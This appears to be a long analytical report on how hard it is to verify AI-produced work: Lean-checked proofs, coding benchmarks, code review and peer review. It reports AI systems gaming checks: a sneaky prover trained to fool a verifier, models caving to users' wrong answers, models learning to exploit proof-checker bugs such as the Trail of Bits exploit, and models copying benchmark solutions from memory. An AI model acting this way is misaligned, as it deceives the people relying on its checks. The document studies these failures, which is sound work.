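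The verifier became harder to fool, because each round showed it the mistakes it had been missing. Zhang and colleagues note that the training also made the first prover's solutions easier for people to check in a limited time. But people became worse at judging the second prover's solutions. Clear writing helps a checker when the writer is honest, but people could not rely on it to tell whether the writer was honest.

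The method needs tasks with known answers, since the verifier has to find out which solutions were wrong. There is also only experimental evidence that the verifier resists the second prover, and a stronger prover might find mistakes that this one didn't. Models that learn to supply an interactive proof with each answer avoid this weakness, but only for tasks where somebody can write the verifier in advance.

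### Claims that are costly to refute

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured how a checker's false passes change as claims become harder to check. The checker is a language model, and the producer is a user who insists on a wrong answer. Eight models, with extended reasoning switched off, first answered a question and then faced three rounds of increasingly direct pressure.

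The logic puzzles give the clearest comparison. Each came with two questions. A single clue was enough to refute the user's answer to one, while refuting the answer to the other required combining between 4 and 16 clues.

| Type of claim | Conversations in which the model ended up adopting the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established fact | 1.3% |
| Puzzle answer that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
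| Puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |

The style of pressure made very little difference. Appeals to authority, other fallacies and emotional appeals did no better than repeating the claim. The user's script was fixed in advance, so these rates apply to a producer that persists without learning from the replies.

On questions with no checkable answer, models took the user's side in 13% of conversations about contested policies and 77% of those about personal choices. Agreeing about a personal choice isn't necessarily a mistake, but the model's agreement is almost no evidence that the choice is good.

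On the harder puzzles, models gave in to a wrong answer 35.5% of the time when they could not solve the puzzle themselves and 3.5% of the time when they could. Yang and colleagues then reran two of the models on these puzzles with the maximum reasoning allowed, and their rates of giving in fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero, largely because the extra reasoning let them find the right answer themselves. On these puzzles, the checkers that resisted a wrong answer were mostly those that could solve the puzzle on their own.

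## Mathematical proof: machine checking and what it leaves out

Unlike the people who relied on those language models, mathematicians have a checker that can't solve problems and whose verdict can't be changed by insistence. A *proof assistant* is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. *Formalisation* means rewriting a theorem and its proof in such a language.

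Mathematics is the research field most favourable to the claim that checking is easier than producing, because mathematicians agree about what makes a proof correct. Even so, somebody who wants to rely on a new proof has four questions to answer:

- Do the steps follow from one another?
- Does the formal statement express the theorem that people had in mind?
- Does the written paper contain the same argument as the formal proof?
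- Do people understand the result well enough to judge what it is worth?

Computers now settle the question about the steps quickly and very reliably. The rest still depends mostly on people.

### What human readers missed

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. Kempe imagined a map on which every country but one has a colour, and the last one touches countries of all four colours. To free a colour, he could take a red neighbour, for example, and swap red and green along the whole chain of red and green countries connected to it. One such swap always leaves a valid colouring. When the last country has five neighbours, the method can need two swaps, and Kempe didn't notice that one swap can disturb the chain the other relies on.

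In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map of 25 countries on which the method in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem fails. Anyone who followed Kempe's two colour swaps on the map could confirm the mistake, although expert readers had missed it for years. The theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a long computer calculation.

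Calculations of that kind are hard for referees to assess. Johannes Kepler conjectured in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills about 74% of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998 that combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts that twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales decided that only a machine could settle the matter. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalise the proof, and he finished it in August 2014.

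### How Lean checks the steps

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2015, is the proof assistant behind the AI proofs of 2026. It has a large outer layer that users can extend and a small inner layer, the *kernel*, that only checks proof steps.

One example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, one number equals a + a and the other b + b, for some whole numbers a and b. Their sum, (a + a) + (b + b), can be rearranged as (a + b) + (a + b), so it is even. A person can write "rearrange" as a single command. Lean's outer layer turns it into a chain of small steps, each applying one law of addition to one expression. The kernel then checks that Lean already has each law and that the law fits the expression. If the outer layer makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the step.

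Users therefore have to trust the kernel and the axioms, but not the outer layer or the author of the proof. In complexity theory terms, the formal proof is a certificate and the kernel is the checking program V. The result of the check doesn't depend on how familiar the ideas are or whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

The largest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 24 working years to read at one line every ten seconds.

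Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded how long computers took to check the proof. One independent kernel accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another in just over three minutes on 64. Some parts can still take a long time to check, because a short line can require a long calculation. Five of the proof's 175,187 files exceeded one checker's default step limit, and passed when Sutherland raised it.

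Checking the steps of a formal proof was easy long before 2026, but writing one was hard. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, defines the "de Bruijn factor" as the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. Its author suspects that the factor is very large for proofs about computation, which would explain why people had formalised so few of them.

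AI models have sharply reduced the work of formalising a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has led an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024, with a five-year grant. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, dozens of Claude agents formalised the theorem in eleven days. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, 29,500 of which the final proof uses. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the code, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Hales's project took years, but it formalised a different proof in an older system, so the two durations are only roughly comparable.

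### When the checker itself is faulty

Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This is a sensible precaution even without any intent to deceive, because a model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof can learn to exploit a bug, just as it can learn to exploit a weak test.

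*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in Lean that the security firm found while using an AI model to review code. When a user requested one character at an impossibly distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. A proof could use both results to conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The firm used the bug to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, and Lean's editor marked the proof as correct.

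The trick worked only because the proof added an axiom that trusts the compiled program, not because of an error in the kernel. Anyone who printed the list of axioms could see the added one. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

The kernel has had bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers publicly analysed such bugs twice in August. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One, con-leche, has a mathematical proof that it accepts only consistent results, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against bugs in the software that runs it.

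Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that several kernels in different languages allow cross-checking, since a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. Like any second check, this depends on the mistakes being independent. Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof, under close human supervision, and also helped to produce the Riemann proof. Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so con-leche's guarantee relies partly on the kernel it is meant to back up. But other kernels, written by different people, also accepted the Riemann proof, and it seems very unlikely that they all share an error that this proof happens to trigger.

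### Which theorem the code proves

Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement people meant to prove. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide on Buzzard's blog Xena, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean with the usual symbol for natural numbers gets a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

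That slip would be noticed, since nobody could prove the false statement. A slip that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a typing error required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because no such n exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

A Lean expert can spot mistakes like these in two lines of code, but statements can be much longer. When Buzzard wrote, the formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, relied on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib, the expert-checked library of mathematics that Lean users maintain. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked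 all of them carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would probably be incomplete, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But this reasoning fails for a definition that is too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally covered every simple group, the theorem would be true but almost worthless.

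The Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check in this respect, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they wrote it, more than a year before Alpöge's proof. The statement is two lines long and covers every complex number s at which zeta is zero, except the even negative numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, where mathematicians already know that zeta is zero, and s = 1, where zeta has no ordinary value. The real part of every such s must be 1/2.

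People with no stake in Alpöge's proof wrote the specification, Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, before he had a candidate proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) relies on this. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof one day after he released the code. Years of earlier work on Mathlib made this speed possible. Four other theorems in the release cover a generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, but not the wider versions that sometimes go by the same name.

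The Yang–Mills problem shows how a formal result can be close to a famous problem without solving it. Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof that it exists in a precise sense and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it.

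The committee released the Lean code around 11 November, with a validation and its own assessment, but did not release the long document. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the code proves only "weak existence". Roughly, it shows that a sequence of ever finer approximations to the theory has some limit, but not that the limit has the properties physicists need. He points out that the official description of the prize problem excludes such a result unless its author also establishes those properties by other means. OpenAI had claimed only a part of the prize problem, and Woit thinks even this was extremely misleading. More runs of the kernel could not answer his objection, because it is about what the theorem means.

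### Whether the paper matches the code

A company may publish a readable paper together with a Lean proof, and readers naturally assume that Lean has checked the paper. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) uses a small example to show why it may not have. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The researchers gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 instead of 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the written proof is still wrong.

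They then compared OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, with its Lean code. The proof, which OpenAI published on 8 September, concludes that a solution can "blow up", or become infinite, within a finite time. One step in the paper controls the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the code needs m + 5 because it adds up a different infinite series. The code also has a different bound on the effect of pressure and reaches it by a substantially different argument.

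Bastounis and colleagues did not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mismatch between paper and code hardly matters to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's estimate with m + 4 derivatives, because no machine has checked that estimate.

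Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical writing faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Like Wentworth's argument about programs, their argument is about a method that must handle every possible text. A translator can usually ask an author to rewrite an ambiguous sentence, so the result doesn't show that careful authors will fail to get a faithful translation.

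The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) has a similar mismatch. Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, found that the Lean proof establishes a slower running time than OpenAI's manuscript claims. The exponent contains log log n in the manuscript and (log log n)² in the Lean code. For 2^1,000,000 variables, this raises the factor multiplying n in the exponent from about 0.02 to about 0.40. Either result would refute the hypothesis, but anyone who builds on the sharper bound relies on the written argument.

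Gaps of this kind are common in the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October. Fewer than half came with Lean code, and Xena's guide reports that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. OpenAI's authors have retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

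### Where review stood in late November 2026

Machine checking has been much faster than human review. Enter.co reports that OpenAI's model found the ETH proof on 16 October and that the company checked it in Lean the next day, nine days before announcing it. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams, who lead the human review, asked for all the raw data and wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification. OpenAI agreed to publish the data and to pay for a conference. The day before the announcement, a panel of mathematical advisers recommended that companies stop choosing reviewers in advance, because this gives some researchers earlier access than others.

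In algebraic complexity, Root.cz (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three independently written checkers, while no thorough review by human mathematicians was on public record.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | Machine checking | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blow-up (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean proof is public | Hansen's group found that the paper and the code differ |
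| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | 6 October | Lean code for fewer than half, sometimes without the main theorem | Three retractions. Nobody had tested all the Lean code systematically by 12 November |
| ETH refuted (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean proof of a weaker running time than the paper's | Under way on 19 November |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean code public from around 11 November | The committee has published an assessment but holds back the long proof. Woit disputes what the result means |
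| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Several kernels accept it, and the statement matches Mathlib's | Mathematicians have begun to map and explain the argument |
| VP ≠ VNP (OpenAI and Anthropic, separately) | 23 November | Lean proofs from both. Three checkers accept Anthropic's | None on public record |

The Clay Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The listing reflects the prize rules rather than any known doubt about the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that a solver must publish in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years, and gain general acceptance among mathematicians.

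### Understanding a result and judging its worth

Even before AI models wrote proofs, mathematicians could check a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020 Fields Medalist Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a theorem by him and Dustin Clausen because he still had small doubts about its proof. A team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides from Lean (2026). But Scholze and Clausen had devised the argument and could explain its purpose.

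The mathematician who announced the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis can't yet explain every part of it. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge acknowledges that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them "might make zero sense". He published only code because the machine-written draft runs to more than 250,000 pages and would be unreadable. He intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

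Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also published an explanatory draft. RH atlas' *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and links each step to its place in the code. It explains that most of the difficulty lies in one estimate about sums over prime numbers. Two well-understood arguments then derive the hypothesis from the estimate, and machines have checked those arguments separately, taking the estimate as given. A reader can therefore concentrate on the estimate. The atlas maps 107 pieces of the code, while the complete exported proof, including everything it uses from Mathlib, has about 1.47 million.

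AI can also write explanations. Woit notes that within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to derive documents like the one the committee was withholding. Such documents may help readers, but someone still has to check that they describe what the code does.

A result can be useful before anyone understands its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture gave a result that spared him some technical complications, but he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 72news.ru. In the same report, Ana Caraiani, a professor at Imperial College London, said mathematics was never only about proving results, because mathematicians also build structures and try to understand them. On that view, a correct proof that nobody can follow leaves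 much of the work undone.

Buzzard thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and mathematicians already had his ideas. The Riemann proof is different because its method is new. According to IBTimes Australia, Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, told Scientific American that a correct and *understood* proof would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics.

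The value of formalisation also depends on how people do it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome a large, coordinated effort but expect a rushed one to do lasting damage. Early definitions need particular care because later work has to build on them. A kernel accepts a correct definition whether it is clumsy or good. It would also accept an endless list of correct sums, such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, that are not worth publishing.

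Mathematicians already knew that famous conjectures were worth proving. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would matter because many other results assume it. But when a new theorem is one that nobody had asked for, even a perfect proof leaves open-ended questions about whether the theorem connects to anything, whether its method might solve other problems, and whether a simpler theorem would have done as well.

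If a specialist needed two days to judge whether one of the 722 manuscripts contains an idea worth pursuing, judging all of them would take about six working years. With Lean, the specialist could skip the search for broken steps in papers whose main theorem it covers, but would still need time to decide which manuscripts deserve attention.

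## Software and empirical research: what checking costs in practice

Outside mathematics, software is probably the easiest kind of work to check, because anyone can run a program and see what it does. Programmers mostly rely on *tests*, each of which runs the program on an input and compares the result with the output it should produce. A set of tests is a partial specification, since it omits inputs nobody thought to try and doesn't check whether colleagues can read the code.

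Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2023 (no), 2024 (yes) and 2000 (yes). A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four passes all three tests but gets 1900 and 2100 wrong. Tests can also fail a correct function, for example one named `leap_year` when the tests call `is_leap` and the request never specified a name.

### Two benchmarks and their tests

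Both faults affect the benchmarks that AI companies use to measure coding skill. SWE-bench takes real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the change that fixed each problem. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own change. A program then runs tests that the model never sees. Some of them failed before the original fix and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass.

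In 2024 OpenAI found that many of SWE-bench's tests were too specific and that some had nothing to do with the reported problem. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 problems as SWE-bench Verified. Developers used this set as a standard measure until OpenAI reported a second audit in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

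| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems the engineers examined | 138 that OpenAI's model o3 often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Engineers per problem | At least 6 | 5 |
| Problems they judged faulty | 82, or 59.4% of those examined | 249, or 34.1% of the whole set |

AI agents also examined the 286 flagged Pro problems, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken (27.4% of the full set). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

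The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely. It still means that at least 16% of the full set is faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had been confident that the rate was between 5% and 10%.

In 49 of the 82 cases, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. In another 26 cases, the tests covered features nobody had asked for. The original change to one mathematical function fixed three reported bugs, and the tests checked all three, although the description given to the model mentioned only one.

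Three experts had approved each of these problems. Reviewers can easily miss an overly strict test because they have to imagine the other correct solutions it would reject. By 2026 auditors could use a model's repeated failures to decide which problems to examine.

Tests that accept wrong solutions are harder to find by auditing the problems that models fail, because they are among the problems that models pass. The audit of SWE-bench Verified did not examine the other 362 problems. In SWE-bench Pro, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of problems, while the AI agents did so for only 4.1%.

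The best score on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. At least 200 of the problems are broken, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. Others may come from models that already had the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of SWE-bench Verified's original fixes or problem texts from memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

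Having models write the tests does not yet fix this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* that test suites written by models in a single attempt, without extended reasoning, accepted only 19–42% of correct programs.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

An answer key has the same weakness. Specialists wrote the very hard mathematics problems in FrontierMath for Epoch AI, and a program can mark a model's answer to each one almost instantly by comparing it with the key. But in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

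The experts who wrote these problems were well placed to check the answers, since they had chosen the questions themselves and knew how they had reached the answers. An error in the key causes correct answers to be marked wrong and answers that repeat the error to be marked right. So Wei's point that an answer key makes marking trivial holds only after somebody has checked the key, which for problems this hard can mean solving them again.

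### Passing the tests and being fit to use

A project might reject a code change even if it passes the tests. Programmers submit a change as a *pull request*, which the project's maintainers review before merging it into the shared code. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared test results with a reviewer's judgment.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's work passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then read 15 of the submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing submissions had too few tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do the main job properly.

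METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed the tests, a third of the time the original work took. Across all 15 submissions the estimate was 42 minutes, more than half. These are rough guesses from a handful of cases. The people making them could also consult the human solution, so the figures leave out most of the effort of finding the faults.

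METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, without telling them who or what had written the code. The maintainers accepted only a third to a half of the pull requests that had passed the tests. Their reasons for rejecting the others ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't solve the problem.

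METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these and thought most of the rest were nearly good enough, so much of the disagreement was about minor improvements. After adjusting for the 68% acceptance rate, METR concluded that roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not be merged.

The tests seldom made the opposite error of rejecting a valid change, at least in this sample. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. OpenAI's audit suggests a higher rate of this error among the problems that models keep failing.

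METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't do better. They had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human developer revises a change after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old, and later models may do better. The test suites ran in minutes but checked less than the maintainers did, and the maintainers rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

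### A firm that doubled its output

Checking can take much less work than writing and still become the bottleneck if writing speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

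| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests the company produced before the change, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 it produced about 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many as before.

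People did not check less in absolute terms. The number of pull requests with a written comment rose from about 39 to about 65 on the same scale, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved twice as many as before without comment. Each person seems to have had a fixed capacity for thoughtful review, and the extra output did not receive it.

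It is harder to tell which faults got past review. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that these measures miss security holes, service failures and code that will be expensive to maintain. A reversal also requires somebody to notice the fault, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

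An optimist can fairly say that the company doubled its output, let machines do much of the reviewing, and suffered no visible harm. Wentworth would reply that visible harm is the wrong thing to look for. The data can't show who is right, and conditions at the company were unusually favourable, with unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code.

Other data suggest that the thinner review isn't limited to this firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI probably account for it. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. In a sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?*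 (2026) found that 79% of the merged pull requests written by a person with AI had no review or comment from anybody else.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

Research papers usually can't be checked by running tests, so journals and conferences depend on reviewers to find errors. Editors at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, have deliberately sent reviewers flawed papers to see what they catch.

Fiona Godlee and colleagues reported the best-known of these experiments in 1998. They introduced eight weaknesses into a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. One in ten found four or more, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports made no real difference.

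In a larger study published in 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues gave 607 reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 major errors in the first paper. Some then received training, but it barely helped, and the average for the third paper was still about three.

A reviewer who finds one fatal flaw has little reason to list the other eight, so these averages may understate what reviewers could find. But that doesn't explain why reviewers who recommended publication missed so much. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the bias in how patients were assigned to treatments, the error that reviewers caught most often.

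Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three people each found 29% of the errors independently, and all the errors were equally easy to spot, together they would find about 64% and miss about three of the nine. Real reviewers would miss more, because they tend to catch the same obvious errors.

Some errors can't be found by reading the manuscript. A result can come from chance, or from a choice the researchers made after seeing the data, and the only reliable check may be to run the study again. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology experiments from peer-reviewed papers. Of the originals, 97% had statistically significant results, compared with 36% of the repetitions. Repeating an experiment takes about as much work as doing it the first time, apart from designing it, so the advantage that optimists claim for checking mostly disappears here.

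### Models looking for known errors

Researchers have begun to test AI models on the same task. In 2025 Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model they tried, o3, found 21% of the errors. Only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error, though some of the others may have been real errors nobody had recorded.

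Later that year Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and tables that don't add up. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. The checker found an average of 5.9 mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2025, up from 3.8 in 2021.

The first study measured how many known errors its model found. The second measured how many of the errors its model reported were real, but not how many it missed. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies. Bianchi's result shows that a machine can already find small factual errors that reviewers missed, and that a person can confirm them one by one. His checker did not assess whether an experiment was the right one to run.

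### Two committees reading the same papers

The NeurIPS conference ran its two-committee experiment on 166 submissions in 2014 and on 882 in 2021. Most of the 77% agreement that Leike quotes comes from papers that both committees rejected. If each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers and they disagree on 23%, then each accepts about 11.5% that the other rejects. Each committee would therefore reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepted.

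Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, later concluded that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They also followed the papers for seven years and found that higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the process had been good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but this result is consistent with the use of partial tests in design, where they are more useful for rejecting candidates than for choosing among those that remain.

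An unreliable check is much easier to exploit when submissions take little effort to produce. Suppose a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance at each attempt. An author who needs a year to write one gains little from that, but a system that writes ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, make this objection to companies that use accepted papers as proof that their AI can do research, because they can report the acceptances and omit the rejections.

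### Research questions graded by people who had answered them

Kirgis and colleagues tried a more careful check. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, and gave each paper's central question to an AI agent. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and computers for experiments. One of each paper's authors then graded the result as if it were a conference submission.

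The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders found the opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the agents' mistakes were errors of judgement. They tested good ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them when the first results disappointed, and settled on narrow negative findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. An automatic test couldn't have caught that mistake, because all the code ran correctly.

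Grading took the experts days, compared with the months they had spent on their own papers. This supports Christiano's view that reviewing research takes less work than doing it. But those months of work also made them such good graders. They knew which datasets mattered and which early ideas deserved a second try because they had faced the same choices. Somebody who delegates a question that nobody has worked on can't hire a checker with that experience.

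Both papers were also poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. The study shows that experts can reject bad work, but not whether they would have caught a polished paper with a subtle flaw. The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either, in up to fifteen rounds of revision, although one outside reviewing tool did for early drafts.

Kirgis and colleagues list other limits. They studied only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon automate research. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. They plan to repeat the work with newer models, which could well produce different results.

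### Christiano's list against the evidence

Few studies measure the effort of both doing the work and checking it. The table also includes two figures discussed earlier, one for the seL4 kernel and Leike's estimate for conference papers.

| Work | Cost of doing it | Cost of checking it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conference paper | Over 1,000 hours | About 12 hours | Nearly half of the accepted papers would fail with another committee |
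| A research question, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues | Months | Days, for people who had already answered it | Whether the graders would catch a subtle flaw |
| A small software change, in the first comparison by METR | 1.3 hours | 26 minutes to repair it once it passes the tests | The time needed to find the faults |
| The seL4 kernel | 2.2 person-years | 11 person-years to prove it correct | Faults in the hardware and start-up code |

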